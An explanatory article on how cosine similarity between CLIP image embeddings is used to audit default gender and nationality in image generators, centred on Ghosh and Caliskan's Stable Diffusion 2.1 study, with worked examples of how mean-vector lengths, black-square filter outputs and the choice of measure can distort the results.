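# Cosine similarity between image embeddings as a measure of demographic defaults in image generators

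## What is compared when images are turned into embeddings?

Cosine similarity between image embeddings measures how alike two pictures are. Researchers who study bias in AI use it to test image generators, which are models that produce pictures from a written prompt. They want to find out what sort of person a generator draws when the prompt doesn't specify. They have it make, say, 50 pictures each of "a person", "a man" and "a woman", then compare the "person" pictures with the other two sets. If the "person" pictures are closer to the "man" pictures than to the "woman" pictures, the researchers conclude that the generator mostly draws men when the prompt doesn't mention gender, and they call men its default.

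Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, did this with Stable Diffusion 2.1, then a widely used open image generator, and reported that the images for "person" were closest to those for "man". The full prompt was "a front-facing photo of a person", which they chose to get faces. The pictures from one prompt form a prompt group, and "a person" is a neutral prompt here because it leaves out the attribute under study. To measure closeness, researchers need an encoder, a network that converts a picture into a vector, or list of numbers.

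### From prompt to picture

In Stable Diffusion, a text encoder turns the words of the prompt into vectors. A second network starts from random noise and, guided by those vectors, repeatedly estimates which part of its input is noise and removes some of it. A decoder then turns the result into pixels.

The same prompt gives a different picture each time because the starting noise is random. (Fixing the "seed", the number that determines the noise, reproduces the picture, but Ghosh and Caliskan let it vary, as it would for an ordinary user.) A single picture of "a person" is therefore weak evidence of a default, so researchers collect sets. A set of fifty is fairly small. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) audited two newer commercial systems, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, and made 400 pictures per generator for each of four neutral prompts.

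Some systems also rewrite the prompt before generating an image. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) measures how much such a rewriter elaborates prompts that name a culture, compared with prompts that name none. The prompt "a person" may reach the generator as a longer description, in which case the images reflect both the rewriter and the generator.

### From picture to vector

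Most of this work uses the image encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. To train it, Radford, Kim and colleagues collected 400 million pictures and their accompanying text from the internet, searching for text that contained one of 500,000 queries (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). The core of the query list was every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia.

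The method trains two networks side by side. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Each training batch contains 32,768 picture-caption pairs, and the task is to match each caption to its picture. After each batch, training adjusts both networks so that the vectors of the true pairs point in more similar directions and the vectors of the wrong pairings (over a billion per batch) point in less similar ones. The captions don't need to be cleaned up or sorted into categories, so the method could run at the scale of the web.

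After training, the image encoder can work alone. It takes in a picture and returns a vector of several hundred numbers, 768 in one common version. This vector, scaled to length 1, is the picture's image embedding.

CLIP's training compares pictures with captions, not with other pictures. Two pictures end up with similar embeddings because each has to lie close to similar captions, so the similarity between two portraits' embeddings depends on what people tend to write under portraits. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that a picture contains far more than its caption mentions, and the image encoder receives the picture without the caption. The embedding that does best on average therefore gives most weight to whatever captions usually name.

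They tested this on images of handwritten digits that varied in colour, size, thickness and a few other respects. They trained five models, each with captions that always named one particular factor, different for each model, and one of the remaining factors chosen at random. In every model, the factor that the captions always named did most to make two embeddings similar. The effect depends on how likely a caption is to mention a thing when it is in the picture, not on how common the word is overall. In LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion web pictures with captions, words for attributes are more frequent than words for objects, yet most of the 98 CLIP-like models that they examined give more weight to objects.

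*Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2017) compared English, Dutch and German descriptions of the same 1,014 photographs, with five descriptions per photograph in each language. The describers often used words such as "black" or "Asian" for people who were not white. They called someone white only to distinguish that person from someone else in the same photograph, with five exceptions, all in English. If web captions follow the same pattern, CLIP's training would have rewarded its image encoder much more for registering that a person is Asian than for registering that a person is white.

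That last step is an inference, since paid describers may not write as people do under their own pictures. Better evidence that captions matter at scale comes from *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), which labelled the perceived gender of nearly 200 million people in an open collection of web pictures and captions. The researchers counted how often men and women appear in pictures whose captions contain particular terms. A straight-line fit on those counts predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion models trained on the collection. This is a correlation across terms and leaves a good deal unexplained, but it makes it unlikely that captions have little to do with the bias.

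### The angle between two vectors

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is the first number of *a* times the first number of *b*, plus the second times the second, and so on. The bottom is the product of the two lengths. The invented vectors p = (3, 4), m = (4, 3) and w = (−4, 3) show how the fraction behaves. By Pythagoras, each has length 5, so the bottom is 25 for any pair.

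- For p and m: (3×4 + 4×3) / 25 = 24/25 = 0.96. The vectors point in nearly the same direction, about 16 degrees apart.
- For p and w: (3×(−4) + 4×3) / 25 = 0. They stand at a right angle.
- For m and w: (4×(−4) + 3×3) / 25 = −7/25 = −0.28. They are about 106 degrees apart, more than a right angle.

Doubling p to (6, 8) changes none of these values. The image embeddings here all have length 1, so the denominator is 1 and the cosine is just the dot product. They are points on the surface of a sphere in hundreds of dimensions, and a high cosine means that two points lie close together. The squared straight-line distance between two points is exactly 2(1 − cosine), so ranking pairs by angle or by distance gives the same order.

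Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, as Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) state in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, but people often describe it as a scale from 0 to 1. Ghosh and Caliskan, for instance, explain that a score nearer 0 means less similarity than a score nearer 1. This is true, but it can lead readers to assume that 0 is the lowest possible score.

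Reading a cosine as a percentage of shared content is a mistake, and it persists because negative scores are rare in practice. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran 5,000 everyday photographs through CLIP's image encoder and compared every pair. The average score was 0.47 and the lowest was 0.05. CLIP's embeddings lie within a narrow cone of directions, so two photographs with little in common still get a clearly positive score. In *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that the embeddings are also unevenly spread within the cone. They cluster around dominant visual patterns, such as large objects in the foreground, and represent rare or fine-grained content less well.

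### Pictures against pictures, and pictures against words

CLIP also produces embeddings for text, so a researcher could drop two of the three image sets and compare the "person" pictures directly with the words "a photo of a man". Many studies of CLIP do something similar, but this is a different measurement from comparing two images, and its scores fall in a different range.

In *Diversity and Diffusion*, Marwood, Baluja and Alon (2023) used Stable Diffusion 1.5, already an old version, to make pictures for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The average cosine was 0.24 between pictures and category prompts, and 0.87 between pictures and category centroids (the average direction of a category's pictures). A comparison with a centroid scores higher than one between two single pictures, because averaging reduces the peculiarities of each picture.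 For vectors of length 1, a rough correction is to square the centroid figure, which gives about 0.76 for two single pictures of the same category, or about three times the score against text.

Despite the low figure, 75% of the pictures were closer to their own prompt than to any of the other 999. The scores are low because picture embeddings and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the space, which Liang and colleagues named the modality gap. Marwood and colleagues found the two regions so distinct that a single flat boundary divides them.

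Researchers still disagree about why the gap exists. Liang and colleagues traced it to the start of training, when two networks with different random settings produce embeddings in two different cones, and argued that CLIP's training objective then keeps the cones apart. Schrodi and colleagues attributed it mainly to information that captions leave out. In their digit experiments, the gap closed when the captions named every factor that varied, even where it had been wide at the start. Mager and colleagues removed both causes by giving two altered copies of the same handwritten digit to two encoders with identical starting settings and no captions. At the low "temperature" typical of CLIP (a training setting that sharpens the contrast between right and wrong pairs), the two sets of embeddings separated almost immediately. This is evidence that the objective can produce a gap by itself, though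 the other two explanations may still account for part of what happens in CLIP.

The dispute hardly matters for audits that compare pictures with pictures, because both embeddings come from the same encoder and lie in the same region. But it is important to keep picture-to-picture scores separate from picture-to-caption scores, since 0.24 is ordinary for a picture and its own caption but unusually low for two pictures.

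### The category that goes without saying

The suspicion that "a person" might mean a man by default predates image generators and has its roots in linguistics. *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) traces the history. Nikolai Trubetzkoy noticed that in some pairs of speech sounds, one member carries an extra feature, or "mark". Roman Jakobson extended the idea to meaning, where "lion" is unmarked and "lioness" carries a mark for female. Linda Waugh then applied it to social categories, with heterosexuality unmarked and homosexuality marked. Deborah Tannen describes the unmarked term as the one that "carries the meaning that goes without saying".

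Linguists disagree about what makes a category unmarked. Joseph Greenberg attributed it to frequency, and others to naturalness, ease for the speaker or cultural dominance. An image generator that nearly always draws men for "a person" fits Greenberg's account well enough, but the pictures alone do not show whether any of the other explanations applies.

Wolfe and Caliskan looked for markedness in CLIP itself. They used CLIP to score how well each of the 86,744 training photographs in FairFace, a dataset of faces labeled by race or ethnicity, gender and age, matched "a photo of a person" and labels such as "a photo of a Black person". If the plain label scored highest, they counted the person as unmarked. The plain label scored highest for 47.9% of the photographs of White people and for 5% or less of those of Black, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian and Latino people. When they compared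 it with gender labels instead, it scored highest for 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women.

The result for race has been only partly replicated. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) repeats the test on three sets of faces, comparing "a photo of a person" with one specific label at a time. For white faces, the generic label was the better match in 51%, 54% and 33% of cases. Its share was significantly lower for the other groups in two of the three sets, which supports the pattern of leaving whiteness unmentioned, but in the set with the 33% share, the specific label usually matched white faces better.

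Both studies compare pictures with words. An audit of an image generator applies the same idea to comparisons between pictures. The generator produces 50 images from the word "person", and the audit measures which groups' images they resemble. The faces in FairFace are photographs of real people, so the asymmetry that Wolfe and Caliskan found comes from CLIP rather than from a generator. It also appears when images are compared only with other images. The image embeddings of White people in FairFace were less similar to one another (0.573 on average) than those of Indian people (0.626). An audit that uses CLIP to compare generated pictures therefore relies on a model that already represents some groups as less marked than others.

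## How is the similarity of two prompt groups calculated, and what does the average contain?

Ghosh and Caliskan's audit of Stable Diffusion 2.1 shows how researchers get from single pictures to one score for two prompts. The procedure has six steps:

1. Write prompts that differ only in the attribute under study.
2. Generate a set of pictures from each prompt. Ghosh and Caliskan made 50 per prompt and did not rerun any.
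3. Encode each picture. They first resized every picture to 256 by 256 pixels.
4. Scale each vector to length 1, so that every cosine is just a dot product.
5. Compare every picture from one prompt with every picture from the other. One "person" picture gives 50 cosines with the 50 "man" pictures, so the whole "person" set gives 2,500.
6. Average the 2,500 cosines.

The result is the cross-group similarity of "person" and "man". Repeating the last two steps with the "woman" pictures gives the cross-group similarity of "person" and "woman". The similarity gap is the "man" score minus the "woman" score.

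*Interpretations, Representations, and Stereotypes of Caste within Text-to-Image Generators* (Ghosh, 2024) used the same procedure to find which castes Stable Diffusion's pictures of a "person from India" most resemble. With 100 pictures per prompt, each score averages 10,000 comparisons. Ghosh treats this number as a reason to take the differences seriously, but the comparisons reuse the same 200 pictures, so they provide far fewer than 10,000 independent observations.

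A single similarity score also reflects things unrelated to the attribute, which is why auditors look at the difference between two scores. *Decoding Diffusion* (2024) gives the example of prompts for a man and a woman that both happen to produce black-and-white pictures. A colour picture will have a low similarity to both sets, so the paper subtracts one similarity from the other, which removes whatever they have in common.

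### The average is a product of two mean vectors

The 2,500 comparisons reduce to one. Dot products multiply out like ordinary numbers, so a·b + a·c = a·(b + c). It makes no difference whether one takes all the dot products and averages them, or first averages the vectors in each group and then takes a single dot product. For *n* neutral pictures with embeddings *p* and *k* pictures from a named group with embeddings *g*:

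$$\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}p_i\cdot g_j=\bar p\cdot\bar g=\|\bar p\|\,\|\bar g\|\cos(\bar p,\bar g)$$

Here $\bar p$ and $\bar g$ are the mean vectors of the two groups. Stanford NLP's *Centroid clustering*, a page from a 2008 textbook, derives the first equality for groups of documents. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024) similarly uses a collection's mean vector to estimate a picture's average cosine to all the others, which is much faster than comparing every pair.

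The second equality is the definition of a cosine, and it matters for an audit because it shows that the score is the product of the two mean vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Only the angle shows whether the two groups' mean vectors point in the same direction.

An invented example with two pictures per group and two-dimensional embeddings shows this. The neutral embeddings are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the named group's are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The four cosines between the groups are 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.7. The mean vectors are (0.7, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.5), and their dot product is also 0.7. They point in the same direction, so the cosine between them is 1. The score is lower because the mean vectors are shorter than 1, with lengths of about 0.99 and 0.71.

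Every embedding has length 1, but the mean vector of a group is shorter unless all the embeddings are identical, because differences in direction partly cancel out. The length of the mean therefore measures how alike the pictures are. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (Yamagiwa and Shimodaira, 2024) states that the average squared length of a set of vectors equals the squared length of their mean plus their variance. For embeddings of length 1, the variance is therefore 1 minus the squared length of the mean. A mean vector of length 0.90 corresponds to a variance of 0.19, and one of length 0.75 to a variance of 0.44.

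Their data come from language models, which give a word a different vector in each sentence. In BERT, the vectors for "once" and "winked" have almost the same average squared length (494 and 486). The variance is 254 for "once", which carries little meaning of its own, and 81 for "winked", so the mean vector for "winked" is longer. Statisticians who work with directions use the length of the mean in the same way. *Token Homogenization under Positional Bias* (2025) explains that this length determines the best estimate of how tightly points on a sphere cluster around their average direction, at least under the standard model.

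The squared length of a mean vector is also very nearly the within-group similarity, except that it includes each picture's comparison with itself, which is always 1. Stanford NLP's *Group-average agglomerative clustering* recommends leaving these self-comparisons out because they make up a larger share of the total in small groups and so inflate those groups' scores. If different pictures have an average cosine of 0.60, the squared length is 0.608 with 50 pictures and 0.64 with 10. The cross-group score doesn't have this problem because it includes no self-comparisons.

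### The closer group can get the lower score

Since the lengths are part of the score, a group can score well simply because its pictures are all alike. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the neutral mean vector has length 0.80. Group A's mean vector has length 0.90 and a cosine of 0.80 with the neutral one. Group B's has length 0.75 and a cosine of 0.90.

- Group A scores 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.576.
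- Group B scores 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.540.

An auditor would report that the neutral pictures are closer to group A, even though B's mean vector is about 26 degrees from the neutral one and A's is about 37 degrees away. A scores higher because its mean vector is 20% longer than B's, while the cosine of B's angle is only 12.5% higher than A's. With 50 pictures per group, these lengths correspond to within-group similarities of about 0.81 for A and 0.55 for B, so A's pictures might all be much the same portrait and B's might be more varied.

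The length of the neutral group's mean vector multiplies both scores, so it changes the size of the gap between them but not their order. If the neutral pictures were more varied and their mean vector had length 0.60, the gap would shrink from 0.036 to 0.027 with every angle unchanged. Two generators could therefore favour A equally and still produce different gaps.

Prompt groups probably differ this much in practice. Ghosh and Caliskan reported variances of 0.1 or more among the pictures for "person from the USA" and a few other countries, and of less than 0.01 for "person from Papua New Guinea". If those figures reflect how spread out the embeddings are, uniformity should have raised Papua New Guinea's score against "person", yet that score was the lowest. So the lengths can't explain that result, though they may matter a lot where two scores are close.

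### A balanced set can lean towards men

The similarity gap can also point to a majority that doesn't exist. Suppose that a share *s* of the neutral pictures look just like the pictures for "a man" and the rest look just like the pictures for "a woman". This is a simplification, since a generator may draw men differently when the prompt says "man", but it makes the effect easy to see. With large groups, the neutral mean vector is $s\bar m+(1-s)\bar w$, where $\bar m$ and $\bar w$ are the mean vectors for men and women. Writing *c* for the cross-group similarity of men and women, the gap is

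$$\bar p\cdot\bar m-\bar p\cdot\bar w=s\left(\|\bar m\|^2-c\right)-(1-s)\left(\|\bar w\|^2-c\right)$$

If the neutral set is half men and half women, *c* cancels, and the gap is half the difference between the two squared lengths:

$$\tfrac12\left(\|\bar m\|^2-\|\bar w\|^2\right)$$

If the squared lengths are 0.70 for men and 0.60 for women, the gap is 0.05 towards men, even though the set contains as many women as men. This happens because the "man" pictures are more uniform, so the men in the set resemble them more than the women resemble the "woman" pictures.

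Ghosh and Caliskan's gap between "man" and "woman" was also 0.05. The squared lengths here are invented, so this match is not evidence that their "person" pictures were balanced, but the gap alone can't rule that out. The manual examination they report alongside the scores is therefore more important than it may seem.

The share of men at which the gap is zero also depends on *c*. With *c* = 0.50, the gap equals 0.20*s* − 0.10(1 − *s*), or 0.30*s* − 0.10, which is zero only when one third of the neutral set are men. A set with 20 men and 30 women still has a gap of 0.02 towards men, so an auditor who used the sign of the gap to identify the majority would wrongly conclude that most of the set are men.

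The gap can still be useful because, by the same formula, it rises linearly with the share of men. If the comparison groups stay the same, a neutral prompt that produces a larger share of men gets a larger gap. *Decoding Diffusion* found roughly this pattern for gender-neutral descriptions of portraits, using vectors from inside the generator instead of image embeddings. Descriptions whose vectors were relatively closer to "woman" tended to produce more pictures that CLIP classified as female. This correlation supports using the gap to rank prompts, but doesn't show whether a gap of zero means an even split.

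Gaps are also hard to compare across attributes. In *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) analysed a widely used test that subtracts a word's average cosine with one set of words (say, female terms) from its average cosine with another. They proved that the result equals a cosine multiplied by the length of the difference between the two sets' mean vectors. The largest possible score therefore depends on how far apart those means are, which can vary between models.

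A completely one-sided image generator can therefore have a tiny gap. In the example with men and women, an all-male neutral set would have a gap of 0.20. But suppose pictures of people from two neighbouring countries look much alike, with squared lengths of 0.70 each and a cross-group similarity of 0.66. A neutral set of people from only one of those countries would have a gap of 0.04, which is smaller than the gap for the balanced set of men and women.

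### Two repairs and their limits

The obvious repair is to divide the cross-group similarity by both lengths, which leaves the cosine between the mean vectors. An auditor can also use the squared distance between the mean vectors:

$$\|\bar p-\bar g\|^2=\|\bar p\|^2+\|\bar g\|^2-2\,\bar p\cdot\bar g$$

The table applies each measure to the invented examples above. For the squared distance, a lower number means closer.

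| Measure | Groups A and B | Balanced set: men and women | Share of men at which the two tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-group similarity | 0.576 and 0.540 | 0.600 and 0.550 | 33% |
| Cosine between mean vectors | 0.800 and 0.900 | 0.946 and 0.936 | 48% |
| Squared distance between mean vectors | 0.298 and 0.123 | 0.075 and 0.075 | 50% |

The cosine between mean vectors correctly ranks group B first. It nearly fixes the balanced case, but men still score slightly higher. When two sets of pictures are mixed in equal numbers, the mixture's direction is closer to that of the set with the longer mean vector.

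Another limit is that these cosines tend to cluster near 1, because averaging preserves whatever direction all CLIP embeddings share. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) found that subtracting the average vector and rescaling brought the average cosine between everyday photographs to zero. Auditors could do the same before comparing groups, but they would have to justify which pictures they used to calculate the average, since the cosines would depend on that choice.

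Linguists who study how words change meaning face the same choice. They collect a vector for each use of a word in two periods, then either average the cosine over all pairs of uses from different periods or take the cosine between the two periods' mean vectors. In *Contextualized language models for semantic change detection*, Kutuzov, Velldal and Øvrelid (2022) used both measures to rank words by how much their meaning had changed, and compared the rankings with human judgments. With the language model ELMo, averaging over all pairs did better for English (a rank correlation of 0.605 against 0.254), while the cosine between means did better for German (0.740 against 0.560). Across five test sets, the correlation between the two rankings averaged only 0.505.

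So the choice of measure can change the findings, and neither measure is always better. Kutuzov and colleagues also found that their methods often gave high change scores to words whose meaning hadn't changed, because a change in how varied a word's contexts are can raise the score too. This is much like confusing direction with length.

The squared distance gets the balanced case exactly right, and in a mixture of this kind it always does. If the neutral set contains more men, its mean vector lies nearer to the men's, and if it contains more women, it lies nearer to the women's. Choosing the group at the smaller distance amounts to a simple correction of the similarity gap:

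$$\text{corrected gap}=\left(\bar p\cdot\bar m-\bar p\cdot\bar w\right)-\tfrac12\left(\|\bar m\|^2-\|\bar w\|^2\right)$$

The correction subtracts the gap that a balanced set would have. In the example, this leaves 0.05 − 0.05 = 0. For groups A and B, it changes a gap of 0.036 towards A into one of about 0.088 towards B. Anyone with the pictures can calculate the correction in seconds, but a reader with only the published cross-group scores cannot, because it also requires the similarity within each named group.

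Statisticians know the squared distance as a special case of maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two sets of data differ. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, give the general formula. One chooses a kernel, which is a function that scores the similarity of two items, and then adds the average score within each set and subtracts twice the average score between them:

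$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb E[k(x,x')]+\mathbb E[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb E[k(x,y)]$$

With the dot product as the kernel (the "linear kernel"), this is the squared distance between the mean vectors. The simplest estimate includes each picture's comparison with itself, which biases the estimate upwards. For two sets of 50 pictures from the same prompt, with an average cosine of 0.60 between different pictures, the estimate should average zero but instead averages 0.016. *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the unbiased version, which leaves out the self-comparisons and divides by *n*(*n* − 1) instead of *n*². This version can fall slightly below zero when the two sets are very alike.

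The squared distance has its own drawback, because it treats a difference in variety as a difference between the groups. Suppose that the neutral mean vector again has length 0.80. One group's mean vector points in the same direction but has length 0.50, because its pictures are very varied. A second group's mean vector has length 0.80 and a cosine of 0.95 with the neutral one. The squared distances are 0.090 and 0.064, so the second group counts as closer even though its mean vector points in a slightly different direction. The squared distance therefore suits someone who wants to know whether two prompts produce the same range of pictures, but not someone who only wants to know which group the typical picture resembles.

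It is also blind to everything except the means. Liu and Gandy mention the linear kernel as an example of one that is not "characteristic", meaning that two different distributions can have a discrepancy of zero. A small invented case in three dimensions shows how this could matter to an audit:

- In one set, half the embeddings are (0.8, 0.6, 0) and half are (0.8, −0.6, 0). The second number might stand for gender, so this set contains men and women.
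- In the other set, half are (0.8, 0, 0.6) and half are (0.8, 0, −0.6). Gender is always 0 here, perhaps because the people look androgynous, and the third number might stand for a light or dark background.

Both sets have the mean vector (0.8, 0, 0), so the squared distance between them is zero. They also have the same cross-group similarity to any third set, and their mean vectors have the same cosine with that set's mean vector. None of the measures in the table distinguishes a generator that draws both men and women from one that draws neither.

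A Gaussian kernel, whose score falls along a bell curve as two points move apart, can distinguish them. With a bandwidth of 1, which sets how quickly the score falls, the squared discrepancy in this example is about 0.09. *M3-Score* (2026) describes an existing measure, CMMD, that combines this kernel with CLIP embeddings to compare generated pictures with real ones, and reports that it agrees with human judgments of quality more consistently than the older standard score does. Its sensitivity to any difference between two sets, including their backgrounds, both helps and limits an audit of defaults, because the score doesn't show which difference produced it.

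No similarity formula can make up for poor embeddings. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied simple linear models like those that recommend films or products. In one common type, the dimensions of the vectors can be rescaled without changing any recommendations, but this changes the cosines between products, and one choice of scaling makes the cosine between any two different products zero. This is less of a problem for CLIP because it is trained on cosines, which is one of the remedies they suggest, but that training compares images only with captions, not with other images.

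### Matched pairs answer a different question

Some studies compare each picture only with its matched counterparts. In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) took captions that mention a person or people and made two more versions of each, replacing that word with "woman" or "women" in one and "man" or "men" in the other. They generated one picture from each version with the same seed, so all three started from the same noise. They got 418 such triplets from one caption collection and used five seeds for each. They compared the picture from each neutral caption with its female and male counterparts and averaged the similarities over the triplets.

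Matching made sense for these prompts because the captions describe hundreds of different situations, so an average over all pairs would mostly have compared pictures of unrelated scenes. Ghosh and Caliskan had one scene and no fixed seeds, so they had no basis for pairing each "person" picture with a particular "man" picture.

The two averages differ by a definite amount. For *n* matched pairs:

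$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\cdot g_i=\bar p\cdot\bar g+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-\bar p)\cdot(g_i-\bar g)$$

The first term on the right is the cross-group similarity over all pairs. The rest is a covariance, which is positive if partners tend to differ from their group's average in the same direction. They usually do, because they share a seed and a caption. For example, if the neutral picture shows a beach at sunset, its partners probably do too.

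In the earlier two-picture example, the average over all pairs was 0.7, but the average over matched pairs depends on how the same pictures are paired. Pairing (0.6, 0.8) with (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) with (0, 1) gives a matched average of 0.6, and swapping the partners gives 0.8.

This is probably one reason why Wu and colleagues' CLIP scores for Stable Diffusion 2.1 (0.820 for neutral and masculine pictures, 0.805 for neutral and feminine ones) are so much higher than Ghosh and Caliskan's, though the prompts were also very different. A matched average measures how much a picture changes when one word changes and everything else stays fixed, while an average over all pairs measures how much the pictures from one prompt resemble those from another in general. The higher scores therefore don't show that the generator distinguishes less between people and women in everyday scenes than in portraits.

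The gap also depends on whether it is calculated over matched pairs or all pairs. Suppose the neutral mean vector has the same dot product with the masculine and feminine mean vectors, so the gap over all pairs is zero. If writing "woman" rearranges the scene more than writing "man" does, the covariance will be smaller for the feminine pictures, and the matched gap will lean towards men. This effect is part of the result for Wu and colleagues, who wanted to detect changes in objects and layout, but it is a confounder for someone who only wants to know which people the generator draws by default.

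Researchers can also choose the pairs after generating the pictures, by looking for the best matches. *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) does this for uses of words in two periods. They point out that the bulk of the data dominates an average over all pairs, and that a mean vector reduces each set to a single point, so both can miss a small cluster. Their one-to-one method pairs the two closest items, sets them aside and repeats until none are left. With a task-specific encoder and vectors reduced to fewer dimensions, it reached a correlation of 0.694 with human judgments, against 0.635 for all pairs and 0.643 for the cosine between means on the full vectors.

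Best matches might help an image audit detect six women in a "person" set of 50, who would barely change an average. However, the method selects high cosines, so its scores are higher than an average over all pairs. In the two-picture example, it would give 0.8. The matches are also made without regard to seed, so they don't measure the effect of changing a word as Wu and colleagues' pairs do.

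## Is "a person" closer to "a man" than to other groups?

In Stable Diffusion 2.1, released in December 2022, images of "a person" were slightly closer to images of "a man" than to images of "a woman". Ghosh and Caliskan found an average cosine similarity of 0.64 between the "person" and "man" images, compared with 0.59 for "woman" and 0.41 for "person of nonbinary gender". Similarity varied much more by nationality, with "person" scoring 0.77 with "person from the USA" and 0.31 with "person from Papua New Guinea".

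Ghosh and Caliskan used 136 prompts and generated 50 pictures for each, or 6,800 in total. One prompt names neither a gender nor a place, and three name only a gender. The other 132 combine each of six continents and 27 countries with "person", "man", "woman" and "person of nonbinary gender". The countries are mostly the five most populous on each continent, with six for Asia and three each for North America and Oceania. The prompts say "a person from Asia" rather than "an Asian person" because the second phrase could refer to an ethnicity.

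They also rated by eye how similar each pair of sets looked, on a five-step scale, and their ratings matched the cosines well. They noted whether faces were light-skinned or dark-skinned, but did not sort them by gender, to avoid misgendering faces from their features. That choice is defensible, but it means the audit has no count of how many "person" pictures looked like men. The gap of 0.05 can't replace that count, because an evenly mixed set can produce the same gap if the "man" pictures are more uniform than the "woman" pictures.

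The score for nonbinary people is low even though that prompt, unlike the other two, contains the word "person". Stable Diffusion's pictures for "person of nonbinary gender" looked quite different from its pictures for "person". The "person" pictures may still include nonbinary people, because a face doesn't show someone's gender identity.

### The gap in 27 countries

Ghosh and Caliskan repeated the gender comparison within each continent and country, for example by comparing "person from Japan" with "man from Japan" and "woman from Japan". "Man" scored higher than "woman" for all six continents and for 23 of the 27 countries. The median gap across all 27 countries is 0.06, close to the gap when no country is named. The table gives a selection, including the four countries where "man" did not score higher.

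| Place named in the prompts | "Man" | "Woman" | "Person of nonbinary gender" | "Man" minus "woman" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Germany | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| UK | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| USA | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| China | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| Papua New Guinea | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Bangladesh | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.39 | −0.02 |
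| Mexico | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.31 | −0.03 |
| Egypt | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.39 | −0.17 |

The scores for men and women are nearly the same for Bangladesh and Mexico. Egypt is a clear exception, with a higher score for women than for men. The gap is as large as Germany's gap in favor of men, and Ghosh and Caliskan don't explain it. Nonbinary people have the lowest score for every country except Papua New Guinea, where all three scores are the same.

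That row is hard to make sense of. The pictures of "a person from Papua New Guinea" were very uniform, and one would expect them to look much like pictures of a man or a woman from the same country. In every other country, the "man" score is at least 0.44, but Papua New Guinea's is no higher than the score between "person from Papua New Guinea" and plain "person", whose pictures show light-skinned faces. The three identical scores may be a coincidence or a copying error. Ghosh and Caliskan published their pictures, so anyone who wants to rely on this row can recalculate it.

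The consistency across the other countries is more persuasive than the single gap of 0.05. But an error that affects every "woman" set would also repeat from country to country, and there is a possible error of this kind.

### Black squares among the "woman" pictures

Stable Diffusion has a safety filter that replaces a picture with a black square when it detects sexual content. Ghosh and Caliskan triggered it with the plain "woman" prompt, and more often with prompts for women from certain countries. The filter blacked out 17 of 150 pictures for Colombia, Venezuela and Peru combined. Their separate detector for sexual content flagged none of the "man" or "person" prompts, so the filter probably removed few pictures from those sets, if any.

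They did not rerun any prompts, and they don't mention excluding the black squares from the similarity scores. They also don't give the number of black squares for plain "woman". If the squares stayed in, they probably lowered the "woman" score, because a black square looks nothing like a portrait.

A small number would be enough to matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that five of the 50 "woman" pictures were black and had an average cosine of 0.20 with the "person" pictures. The other 45 would then average

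$$\frac{0.59-0.1\times0.20}{0.9}\approx0.63$$

and nearly all of the gap with "man" would be gone.

Black squares could account for some of the small gaps, including the headline one, but probably not for the larger ones. Under the same assumption, 17 of the 50 pictures of British women would have to be black squares to produce the UK's gap of 0.16, which is very unlikely because those pictures scored low for sexual content.

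### Closer to the USA than to Papua New Guinea

The differences between places are too large for this kind of doubt. "Person" scored 0.71 with "person from Europe", 0.68 with North America, 0.64 with Oceania, 0.49 with Latin America, 0.43 with Asia and 0.41 with Africa. (The abstract swaps the last two, giving 0.43 for Africa and 0.41 for Asia. The full table has them the other way round, and the results section agrees with the table. The ranking of the other continents is the same either way.)

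The country scores fall into two clusters with nothing in between:

- The USA, the UK, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, France, Canada, Italy and Russia score between 0.61 and 0.77, with an average of 0.70.
- The other 18 countries score between 0.31 and 0.47, with an average of 0.41.

The gap between the clusters is 0.14, almost three times the gap between "man" and "woman". Grouping countries by continent hides some of this division. Mexico scores 0.47, the same as China and Japan, and belongs in their cluster rather than with the USA and Canada.

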